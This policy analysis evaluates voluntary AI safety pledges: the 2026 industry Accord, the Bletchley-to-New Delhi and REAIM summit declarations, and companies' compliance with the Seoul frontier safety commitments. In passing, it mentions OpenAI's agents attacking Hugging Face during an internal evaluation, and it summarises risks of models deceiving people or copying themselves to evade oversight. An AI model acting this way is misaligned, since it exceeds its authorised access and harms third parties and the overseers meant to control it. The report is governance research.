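4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outsiders, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The 2026 promises go further than the 2023 text in two ways. First, the earlier red-teaming promise focused on major public releases, while the first layer also covers models in training. This matters because an unreleased prototype was one of the models involved when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. Second, the new board committees must follow up on problems, a job the 2023 signatories did not have to give to anyone outside management.

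The Accord is shallower on public disclosure, since none of its four layers requires a company to publish anything. The outside assessors report to the board, and the public might never learn what they found. Researchers who wanted to repeat the scoring exercise would have even less to work with than in 2023, when public reporting was one of the eight commitments.

The Accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The Federal Trade Commission, which can act against deceptive business practices, might pursue a company that publicly claimed to have an independent auditor and had none, but probably not one that hired a lenient auditor.

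The text does allow for a binding successor, saying that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". By Floridi's indicators, this is too weak to count as preparation for a law because it has no timetable. The Accord does better on duties for identifiable actors, since each company has to assign the work to a team and a board committee. When the companies signed the Accord, it had no deadlines and no provision for reporting to the government.

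### The December deadlines

Some deadlines came two months later, when members of the administration's AI task force met the six signatories on 3 December, with SpaceX now representing xAI. CNA (2026) reported the White House's account of what they had settled.

| Deadline | What each company is to do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety | Agreed |
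| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for introducing internal controls | Agreed |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Committed |
| 31 January 2027 | Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance with the Accord | Aim |

The companies said they would do the first three, though none is legally binding. The board review is only an aim, so a company whose committee first met in April could say that it had tried. That committee is supposed to make sure that problems get fixed.

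The firm items also vary in how much they require. By the end of December, a company must have hired an auditor, but the auditor need not have examined anything. For internal controls, the company must announce a process in December and have minimum standards in January. CNA's report does not specify what those standards are or who will judge whether they are high enough.

Even so, the meeting made the Accord easier to check, because "hire an external auditor by 31 December" sets a deadline that "work with an independent auditor" does not. On 1 January, a journalist can ask each of the six companies for its auditor's name.

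The auditor deadline probably changes little at Anthropic and OpenAI, which already had outside assessors. It is slightly unclear whether those assessors count, because the Accord allows "an auditor or evaluator" and the December statement mentions only an auditor. The deadline could matter more at the other four companies, if they weren't already planning a similar arrangement. The most informative evidence of its effect would be a company such as xAI or Meta hiring an assessor in late December and saying it did so because of the Accord.

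### Who counts as an independent auditor

Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that assesses other companies' cybersecurity and sells AI assurance. She calls the third layer a loophole (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). The Accord does not specify who is qualified to assess, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality.

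One of her examples is a firm that helps design a company's controls and then audits them. Another is an evaluator who accepts a narrow assignment and writes a favourable report, which customers mistake for approval of the whole system. Suppose a developer asked its auditor to check only whether staff had completed the required cybersecurity tests. The auditor could truthfully report that they had, even if the tests were far too easy.

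Desai has an obvious interest, since her firm would gain business if companies had to use accredited assessors. But her complaint about the text is easy to confirm. The quoted clause uses the word "independent" without defining it, and Business Standard also notes that the Accord establishes no common auditor or single testing method. None of the December milestones that CNA lists defines the word either.

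Desai's remedies deserve more caution. She wants auditors to meet minimum qualifications, disclose commercial relationships, publish their methods and have their work reviewed by outsiders, with accreditation where appropriate. Disclosure would take little effort and be hard to object to. Accreditation might favour established audit firms over small nonprofits such as METR, which know much more about how models behave, and Desai herself says that technical evaluators and assurance professionals are both necessary. The chemical industry's experience with compulsory certification is also discouraging.

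The companies have agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so they could write a definition themselves. They would then be setting the criteria outsiders use to judge them.

### Whether the Accord displaced a law

On the day of the signing, House Speaker Mike Johnson behaved much as Floridi's displacement argument predicts. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reported that he praised the industry's "statement of principles" instead of describing any future legislation. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that Vice President JD Vance also praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them.

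A politician can use a declaration in this way even if it did not change the outcome. The bill that failed that day was the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, which Mark Warner of Virginia had introduced with fellow Democratic senators Brian Schatz and Andy Kim (PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* (2026) names all three). It would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with enforceable standards. Developers of frontier models would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger.

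This text went much further than the Accord, which gives the government no access to models. It also differed from the bill that Sen. Mark Warner had introduced in July, which combined mandatory testing with voluntary incident reports, according to his office (2026).

Warner asked the Senate to pass the new bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if a single senator objects (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected. He said the bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with the growing number of differing state laws, warned about competition with China, and opposed legislating "hastily or in a closed manner".

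The Accord does not appear in any of the reasons Roll Call reported for the objection. The timing is also weak evidence against a connection. According to Roll Call, the objection came before the text was published later on Tuesday, but Cruz may well have known what was coming.

The stronger evidence is that federal legislation was in trouble long before. In June, Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* reported that the chances of passing any AI bill in 2026 were shrinking daily. When a reporter asked Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's leading Democrat, whether Congress could pass one, she replied, "It's June." By mid-September, Johnson was arguing that an emergency session on AI would make the United States "lose the race to China" (CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*).

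On 16 September the Senate had also failed to pass a narrower bill from Republican John Kennedy that would have required developers to install an emergency off switch. Another Republican, Rand Paul, objected to it, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Since one objection could block even a narrower Republican bill, a Democrat's proposal for a new regulator had almost no chance under the same procedure.

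Cruz was working with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, on a separate bill about catastrophic risks. Apparently as part of the same talks, Senate negotiators had drafted a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). But early on 29 September, hours before the signing, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled. Cruz said there was no bipartisan agreement and that the committee could not take up the bill until the session after the November elections.

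So the Accord very probably did not prevent a law in September. If Congress had only a 2 percent chance of passing a strong law before the elections, the Accord could have reduced that chance by at most two percentage points.

The effect on later legislation could be larger. The main House bill on frontier models, the FRONTIER Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the bill's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI package could be ready for a vote in December. If members who had supported the bill began to say that the Accord made it unnecessary, that would be evidence that the Accord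 was displacing legislation.

Losing such a bill would have some benefit for safety, though, because state laws would stay in force. For three years, the package would override state laws on how companies build AI models, and the sponsors' plan would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules.

The Accord may also have displaced something stronger, a regulator that the White House had considered. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Bloomberg report that the administration was considering an independent body, based on FINRA, to vet frontier models. FINRA is the self-regulatory body that oversees American stockbrokers and can fine them. The Accord keeps the idea of industry standards but has no body that could enforce them. Proving that officials dropped the regulator because the companies had agreed to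 sign would take documents or testimony from inside the White House, since the administration could also have lost interest for other reasons.

There are also signs that the Accord could help bring about a law. Thom Tillis, a Republican senator, told reporters on the day of the signing that the process might begin with the industry working out which rules it could operate under, perhaps with some form of certification. Legislators who took that view could turn the four layers into a statute fairly easily, because each layer already gives a company a specific task. They would need to add a definition of independence, a duty to publish and a penalty.

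## Summit declarations on civilian and military AI

Since 2023, governments have also made non-binding promises to one another about AI at two series of summits. One series, on civilian AI, started at Bletchley Park in England. The other, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), started in The Hague. The civilian declarations gained signatures as governments dropped their promises on severe risk. The military declarations became more specific, and the latest has the fewest signatures.

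### Severe risk in the civilian declarations

At Bletchley in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU recognised that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", intentionally or not. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and a loss of human control. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, lists both the United States and China as signatories, and New Zealand joined a year later. The governments made comparatively modest promises to develop their own risk-based policies, support a network of safety research, meet again in 2024, and "as appropriate act".

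The *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), issued at the AI Seoul Summit in May, was more specific and described two severe risks. A model might help terrorists or other non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit, in France. Twenty-seven countries and the EU signed, but China, Brazil and Ireland, which had signed at Bletchley, did not. AI companies made separate pledges in Seoul, including one to set their own thresholds.

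The declaration from the Paris summit in February 2025 has no thresholds and describes no severe risk (AI Action Summit, 2025). In it, governments praised the two earlier summits, took note of "the voluntary commitments launched there", and promised to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity". They didn't mention the Seoul ministers' plan to have proposals ready in time for Paris. The ministers hadn't assigned this work to any particular body, so nobody had to explain why the declaration contained no proposals.

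It is unclear whether the Paris declaration was weakened from an earlier draft, because no known draft had stronger wording. Transformer's *Leaked* published a version dated 30 January that is almost identical to the final text. EU governments approved the declaration on 6 February, four days before the summit opened, according to the Council of the EU's *End of Written Procedure* (2025). The Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), a copy circulated on 7 February, differs noticeably from the final text in only one sentence, about mapping existing governance efforts.

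The stronger alternative was the Seoul statement, which France had signed nine months earlier. Transformer suggested that the summit's leadership was behind the omission, since its head, Anne Bouverot, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction". Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI called the draft a "wasted opportunity" to build on the earlier summits.

### Why the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign in Paris

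The list of signatories has 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations* gives 61 countries and the same two organisations, so three countries probably signed late. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Turkey had also signed at Bletchley but are missing from the list of 58, though the two refusals got most of the attention.

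The United States declined to explain why it refused to sign the declaration, according to the Law Gazette. Vice President JD Vance told the summit, "I am not here to talk about AI safety." RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* cites a report in *The Times* that the Americans had insisted on a text with no reference to existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. If that report is right, they got only the first, since the declaration kept several references to the UN and a passage on AI's use of energy.

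The American demand probably wasn't why the declaration omitted existential risk. The leaked draft already did not mention it ten days after President Trump took office, and given Bouverot's views, France would likely have left it out anyway.

Britain gave nearly the opposite explanation. A spokesperson quoted in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* said the declaration provided too little "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. A minister repeated this five months later in a letter to a member of the House of Lords (Twycross, 2025). Downing Street denied following Washington.

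Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, was sceptical, telling the BBC that it was hard to find anything in the text for the government to disagree with. The University of Oxford's *Expert Comment* attributed the refusal partly to strategic alignment with the United States. Before the summit, Herbie Bradley, a former employee of Britain's AI Safety Institute, had argued that Britain should strongly consider refusing a text like the leaked draft if the Americans did.

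Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration on the grounds that it had too little on global governance and national security. That complaint was accurate, but in February 2026 Britain signed the New Delhi declaration, which has even less on global governance and nothing on national security. By the standard it applied in Paris, Britain should have refused again. One obvious difference was that the United States, which had not signed in Paris, signed in New Delhi. The official explanation for Paris is therefore hard to take at face value, though Britain may have lowered its expectations by New Delhi or wanted to please its Indian hosts.

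### What the United States and China both signed in New Delhi

The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) contains the word "voluntary" ten times but never "risk" or "safety". Governments came closest to addressing severe risk when they noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". They also recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures".

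Most of the text is about spreading the benefits of AI. Governments "take note" of a voluntary charter on access to AI resources, a collection of successful uses that other countries can copy, a network of scientific institutions, and guidance on retraining workers. The item most closely related to safety is the Trusted AI Commons, an optional, shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices.

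This text would have suited an American government with the objections *The Times* reported in Paris. It does not mention existential risk or the UN, and it treats the environment mainly as a matter of energy efficiency.

Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that the declaration came out late on a Saturday, a day after most people expected it. Delegates don't seem to have spent the extra day removing safety clauses, because a draft from 10 February, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), has almost exactly the same wording. Any argument over the content was mostly finished by then, and the organisers may have needed the extra day to collect signatures. The draft is labelled "revised", so there was at least one earlier version, which might contain evidence of a stronger proposal.

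News reports gave different numbers of signatories, but the figures are fairly easy to reconcile. UNN's *86 countries signed a declaration on "safe" artificial intelligence*, based on a report by the news agency AFP, counted only states. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gave 88 countries and international organisations, which matches 86 states plus the two organisations on the published list, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. That list has 87 states, or 89 names in total, so one more state had apparently signed by the time it was published. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* later gave a total of 91.

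### How the military texts became more specific

The first REAIM summit, in February 2023, ended with a 25-point Call to Action. Courthouse News reported that 60 countries joined it, including the United States and China, and that another 20 attended without signing. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* counted 57 states, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia.

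The Call asked countries to ensure that "humans remain responsible and accountable" for decisions when they use military AI. The Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Endorsing Countries and Territories* (2023) describes the endorsers as countries that "underline the need" to put responsible use higher on the political agenda. A government could do that without changing anything in its armed forces.

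In Seoul in September 2024, 61 states supported a Blueprint for Action, according to the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The United States was one of them. Lee's *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out* reported that China did not support the Blueprint, though it had endorsed the Call to Action. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, said that the previous summit had been about "shared understanding" and that governments were now "getting more towards action" (NDTV's *South Korea Summit Announces 'Blueprint' For Using AI In The Military*).

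In the most striking clause of REAIM's Blueprint, *Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, governments stressed the need to keep humans in control of every action critical to a decision about using nuclear weapons. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, also picked out the clauses on data governance and legal reviews of new weapons.

The Blueprint's nuclear clause added little to the commitments of the states it most concerned. The United States, Britain and France had already made the same promise in 2022. China refused the Blueprint, but two months later President Xi agreed with President Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. South Korean officials acknowledged that the Blueprint overlapped heavily with existing principles, such as a 2023 American declaration (Dawn's *South Korea summit announces 'blueprint' for using AI in military*).

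The third text, Pathways to Action, came from A Coruña in Spain in February 2026. It has much more that a defence ministry could put on a to-do list. REAIM (2026) recommends that governments:

- write testing requirements into their procurement processes, and match each system to the uses for which someone has tested it;
- keep audit trails throughout a system's life, with a way to report incidents;
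- train operators and their commanders before a system enters service;
- designate a national focal point, such as a "Chief Responsible AI Officer".

The signatories named loss of control and escalation among the risks of military AI. They also warned that AI capabilities might advance faster than methods for checking them, citing artificial superintelligence as a possible case. About two weeks later, many of the same governments signed the New Delhi declaration, which does not mention risk.

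Not all the changes made the military text firmer. The drafters left out the nuclear clause. Governments "invite all stakeholders, as applicable" to follow the recommendations, which makes the whole list voluntary. They only "consider" risk assessments and "encourage" appointing focal points. The recommendation on legal reviews adds little for most signatories, because a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions already requires them to review new weapons.

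### Why fewer states signed in A Coruña

Of the 85 countries at the summit, 35 signed Pathways on the day, but the United States and China did not. In The Hague, about three-quarters of the countries attending had signed. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45 signatories, so ten more governments signed Pathways later. The fall from about 60 is therefore smaller than first reported, but still large.

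Reuters reported two explanations, both carried by Asia Financial. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Several attendees said tension between the United States and its European allies had made countries hesitant to sign joint agreements.

China's record fits Afina's explanation, because it endorsed the vague 2023 text and then declined the two more specific ones. But the total stayed at around 60 between 2023 and 2024, so governments did not leave in large numbers the first time the text became more detailed. The ten late signatures also suggest that concreteness was not a lasting obstacle for those governments, because the text was already finished when they signed. They presumably needed more time or a calmer political moment.

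The American refusal is weak evidence for either explanation. A year earlier the Trump administration had refused the Paris declaration, which was far vaguer than Pathways, so a text did not have to be concrete for the administration to reject it. The refusal also does not show that the quarrel with Europe mattered, since the administration might have rejected new limits on its armed forces whoever proposed them.

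The list of 45 somewhat supports the transatlantic explanation. Most NATO members signed, but Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which depend heavily on American protection, did not. However, all four also border Russia, and Brekelmans described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves more than their adversaries do. This incentive problem, the same one as in the tariff model of Downs and colleagues, would make a country bordering Russia wary of concrete rules even if it had excellent relations with Washington.

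Some governments are probably absent for political reasons and others because the text was concrete, but the published lists do not show how many fall into each group. Governments that endorsed the Blueprint but not Pathways would provide better evidence if they explained which clauses they objected to, if any.

### Depth and participation compared

The depth ratings below are judgements about whether the text gives governments a task specific enough for an outsider to check, and whether that task goes beyond what most signatories already did or had to do. "None" means no task related to safety, "very low" means general aims only, and "low" means at least one identifiable commitment, mostly in line with existing plans or policy. "Moderate" means some tasks are both checkable and new for many signatories. All seven texts are shallow by the standards of a treaty.

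| Text | Most specific safety provision | Depth | States | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Support a research network and meet again | Low | 28, later 29 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul ministerial, 2024 | Aim to propose severe-risk thresholds before the next summit | Moderate | 27 | Yes | No |
| Paris, 2025 | Continue work on information integrity and transparency | Very low | 58, later 61 | No | Yes |
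| New Delhi, 2026 | Recognise a voluntary collection of tools | None | 87 | Yes | Yes |
| REAIM, The Hague, 2023 | Keep humans responsible for decisions | Very low | 57 to 60 | Yes | Yes |
| REAIM, Seoul, 2024 | Keep human control over nuclear use | Low | 61 | Yes | No |
| REAIM, A Coruña, 2026 | Testing in procurement, audit trails, focal points | Moderate | 35, later 45 | No | No |

In both the civilian and military series, the text with the deepest commitments has the fewest signatures. Downs and colleagues noticed the same pattern in treaties. But the two series contain only seven texts, and the number of civilian signatures partly reflects who was invited. Britain invited a limited group to Bletchley, while India wanted as many countries as possible.

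K4DD's *Shaping the Future of AI* (2025) argues that non-binding agreements attract participants more easily because breaking them carries no built-in penalty. The military AI summits show that the lack of a penalty is not always enough. Nobody could punish a government for ignoring Pathways, yet 40 of the 85 countries present have not endorsed it.

For severe risk, whether the United States and China sign matters more than the number of signatures, because those two countries host nearly all the developers of frontier models. Both signed at Bletchley, the only one of the four civilian texts to combine their signatures with an explicit warning of catastrophe. However, signing a warning requires little of a government. When the Seoul ministers added a plan to define thresholds, China did not sign. Both countries signed again in New Delhi, but that text contained no such warning. Governments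 returned to evaluation and incident reports in the Paris Call of November 2026, which neither country signed.

### The safety institutes and the scientific report

The first two government institutes for testing AI models were not a result of the Bletchley Declaration, though its defenders can point to such institutes in support of it. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced the British institute on 26 October 2023, six days before the summit. It grew out of a taskforce his government had set up earlier that year. Privacy Laws & Business' *UK, US, China and EU commit to cooperate on AI* reported that the United States announced its institute at the summit. This was two days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. American officials must have planned the institute before anyone signed at Bletchley.

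The summit may still have brought the American announcement forward, since ministers like to have something to announce at such meetings. But the meeting could have had that effect without a declaration. The signatories mentioned only "relevant public sector capability" and did not promise to found institutes.

Summit declarations are more likely to have influenced the AI safety institutes that opened later. Japan launched one in February 2024, and Canada and South Korea followed that November. By then, the leaders at the AI Seoul Summit (2024) had jointly supported efforts to "create or expand" such bodies. But these governments may have been copying Britain and the United States more than carrying out anything they had signed.

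The network between the institutes is better documented. On the second day at Bletchley, leaders of ten countries, not including China, and the EU met AI companies to discuss safety testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records the outcome. Six months later in Seoul, the same ten countries and the EU issued a statement, published by the UK government as *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). They presented it as "following on from" Bletchley and acknowledged the testing session by name. China Daily (2024) reported that they had agreed to launch an international network, which held its first meeting in San Francisco that November.

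The network came mainly from a small group that met alongside the larger one. The 28 countries had promised an "internationally inclusive" research network, but the one governments built left out China.

The International AI Safety Report also began as a British plan. In his October speech, Sunak said he would propose a panel of experts to report on the state of AI science. The Bletchley signatories promised only to help provide "the best science available for policy making", without naming a report. About 30 countries, the EU and the UN then nominated advisers, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the writing. Ministers in Seoul noted the interim edition and looked forward to the final one, which came out in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit.

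A second edition of the report followed in February 2026, although governments did not mention the report in the Paris or New Delhi declarations. It probably survived because it had a chair and a secretariat that Britain paid for. The British and American institutes also survived and still test models, although both governments removed "safety" from the institutes' names in 2025.

Britain would almost certainly have created its institute without the Bletchley summit, and the United States would probably have created something similar. The report and the network would have been much less likely without a summit where governments could agree to take part. The Declaration's own contribution is less clear. Its broad wording may have helped bring China into the summit and then the report, but the summit could have launched both the report and the network without the Declaration.

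### Whether any military changed its policy

The REAIM process has led to further diplomacy. The Netherlands and South Korea, which co-organised the first summit, took the subject to the UN General Assembly. The Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI in December 2024 and another a year later. The Dutch government also set up a commission of experts, and the signatories in A Coruña noted its report. These results can be traced to the process, but they are discussions and advice, not changes in how an army buys or uses AI.

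The signatories' own account suggests that little had changed by 2026. Their list of developments since the Seoul summit named UN resolutions, a UN report and the separate treaty talks on autonomous weapons, but no national policy. They also declared themselves convinced that "the time has come to take steps towards operationalization" of the earlier principles, so after two summits they were still describing implementation as something to begin. Armed forces may have changed their procedures without publishing them, so this does not prove that nothing happened.

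The best-known national policies did not come from the summits. The US Defense Department adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020 and updated its directive on autonomous weapons in January 2023, a month before the summit in The Hague. NATO adopted principles of responsible use in 2021. Britain's Ministry of Defence published detailed rules on dependable AI in November 2024, two months after the Blueprint, but the rules implemented a policy from 2022. They called for senior officers responsible for AI in each part of the ministry, more than a year before governments recommended a similar post in A Coruña.

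Appointments of responsible AI officers are also the easiest test of whether Pathways has an effect. Most of the 45 signatories have smaller armed forces and less developed AI policies than Britain. If several of them appoint such an officer over the next two years and cite Pathways as the reason, it will have had an effect that is hard to attribute to earlier American or British policy.

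## The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company agreed to publish a frontier safety framework before the next summit, in France, explaining which risks it would treat as intolerable and what it would do if a model posed them. Ministers at the Seoul summit made a less definite plan to propose thresholds for severe risk, and never carried it out.

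Sixteen companies signed at first. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists the main American developers, Mistral from France, Zhipu from China and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, among others. Four more signed later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

### What the companies promised

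AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text, which has eight numbered commitments. The first four describe how a company should handle a dangerous model:

1. It assesses the risks of its models, including before it deploys them.
2. It sets thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, explains how it chose them, and monitors how close its models are.
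3. It explains which safeguards will keep the risk within those thresholds.
4. It sets out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. "In the extreme", it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards cannot keep the risk below the threshold.

The other four cover investment in these abilities, internal responsibilities, public transparency, and outside involvement. The companies also reaffirmed eight practices that match the 2023 White House commitments almost item for item.

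The promise to stop goes much further than anything in the 2023 text. A company that kept it might have to abandon a model after paying for most of its training, while a rival carried on. Keeping the promise to publish a framework takes a few months of staff time.

### Who decides that a risk is intolerable

Each company sets its own thresholds. It should take input from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate", but it doesn't need anyone's approval. The thresholds should also align with international agreements that the home government has joined. Governments had not agreed on any such thresholds, and the ministers' plan, which would have been the obvious source for them, was unfinished.

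Suppose one company sets its threshold at a model that doubles a novice's chance of making a biological weapon, and another sets its threshold at a model that multiplies the chance by ten. If each built a model that tripled the chance, the first company would have to act while the second could release its model, and both would be keeping their commitments.

The company also judges whether it has reached its own threshold, and it may continue developing and deploying a model if it assesses that the remaining risk is low enough. It can withhold information that is commercially sensitive or would increase risk, if the harm from publishing would be disproportionate to the benefit. Under the eighth commitment, it agrees to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in its assessments, so a company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so.

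The definition of frontier AI also lets some companies avoid the commitments. It covers models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", which, read literally, excludes every model slightly less capable than the leader. Companies may also change their approach as the science develops, provided they publish the changes and their reasons.

It is unclear whether anyone weakened the text to get these signatures, because no earlier draft is known. The closest thing to a stronger alternative is Anthropic's September 2023 policy, in which the company promised not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. In Seoul, companies that had made no such promise agreed to a version of it. At the time, Fortune (2024) criticised the agreement for having no legal weight and no specific thresholds.

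Two parts of the text are firm, though. It set a public event as the deadline for the companies' frameworks, so it is possible to check whether each company met it. The companies also accepted that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached".

### Who published a framework

The British and South Korean governments gave nobody the job of checking, so METR, the nonprofit evaluator, kept a public list.

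| Outcome | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Framework published before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google |
| Framework published later, by the time of the Paris summit | Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon |
| Draft at the Paris summit, final version in August 2025 | xAI |
| Absent from METR's first list after the summit, added later | NVIDIA |
| Published something else | IBM, Samsung |
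| Published no framework | 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

IBM summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Neither is a framework for severe risk. So twelve of the 20 signatories did what they had promised, one or two of them late. None of the three Chinese signatories kept their commitments. Some of the companies that published nothing may have thought they had no frontier model, but they could have said so or declined to sign.

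Twelve of the 20 signatories complied, but three of them already had frameworks before signing. Google DeepMind dates its first version to 17 May 2024, four days before the signing. The timing of later releases is unusually good evidence that the deadline affected the others. When *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) appeared that September, only four companies had published a framework by its definition. Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in early February 2025, within about a week of the Paris summit. xAI released a draft in the same period, and Google updated its framework on 4 February.

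The Seoul commitments probably explain why companies in three countries finished similar documents in the same two weeks. Some would probably have written a framework eventually, because European rules were on the way, but the commitments set the deadline. Cohere and Amazon might well have waited for a law.

### What the frameworks contain

A company could meet the deadline with a document that committed it to very little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve frameworks for SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management. They used 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance. The criteria adapt practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0 percent on a criterion it did not mention and 100 percent if it met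 the highest possible standard. "We may consider" scored lower than "we will". One researcher scored three of the groups, another scored governance, and two more reviewed everything.

| Company | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% |
| OpenAI | 33% |
| G42 | 24% |
| Meta | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% |
| Microsoft, Amazon | 18% |
| xAI, NVIDIA | 16% |
| Magic | 11% |
| Naver | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% |

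The median score was 18 percent. These scores do not measure compliance with the Seoul text, which does not call for most of the 65 items. Stelling and colleagues call their standard aspirational, and it comes from an earlier proposal that shares an author with the study. SaferAI also helped G42 write the framework that ranked third. A low score may mean only that a company has not documented everything it does.

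It is fairer to compare each company with what the others have already promised. A framework that combined the best passage any of the twelve companies had written on each criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. Most of the companies could therefore have promised much more by adopting what others had already written.

Some of the criteria bear directly on the Seoul promises. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, which is hard to reconcile with the agreement that outsiders should be able to tell when a model has crossed a threshold. No company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. The frameworks did better on procedure, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50 percent for explaining how the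 company decides whether to go ahead with a model.

Other assessors rank the companies differently. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point above Google DeepMind, while the website AI Lab Watch gave Google 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. AI Lab Watch looked at what companies do as well as what they promise in their frameworks, which probably explains the difference in rankings.

xAI's framework shows how a company can weaken its own text. The February 2025 draft had specific capability thresholds. In July, xAI released Grok 4, whose results on cybersecurity tests exceeded the draft's thresholds, and in August it published a final framework without them. It had also released the model without the safety report that its draft had promised. Stelling and colleagues do not show that xAI removed the thresholds because of Grok 4, but the order of events is hard to ignore. The company had technically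 met its promise to publish a framework, six months late.

### The letter about Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 with no safety report. By 9 April, Fortune (2025) had accused the company of breaking promises it made to the White House and at the summit. TIME reported that Google published a short model card, which summarises how a company built and tested a model, 22 days after the release. On 28 April Google added a 17-page document with test results. The document mentioned outside testers but did not name them.

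On 29 August the campaign group PauseAI published an open letter from British parliamentarians to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Press reports gave 60 signatories, and PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) lists 63, including members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The signatories accused the company of breaking the eighth commitment, to explain how outsiders take part. They asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish a timeline for its safety reports, and to disclose who outside the company tested each model and when.

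Google replied that it was "fulfilling our public commitments", including the Seoul ones, and that Britain's AI Security Institute and others had tested the model. It had earlier said that the March release was "experimental" and that a model card would come with the full launch. But Google had already given the model to all its free users, hundreds of millions of people.

The complaint about delay is weaker than it looks because the Seoul text has no deadline for reporting on a particular model, so Google could say that it had tested before the release and reported afterwards. The complaint about outside testers is much stronger. Google needed only one sentence to explain "how, if at all" governments were involved, but it had not answered when journalists asked.

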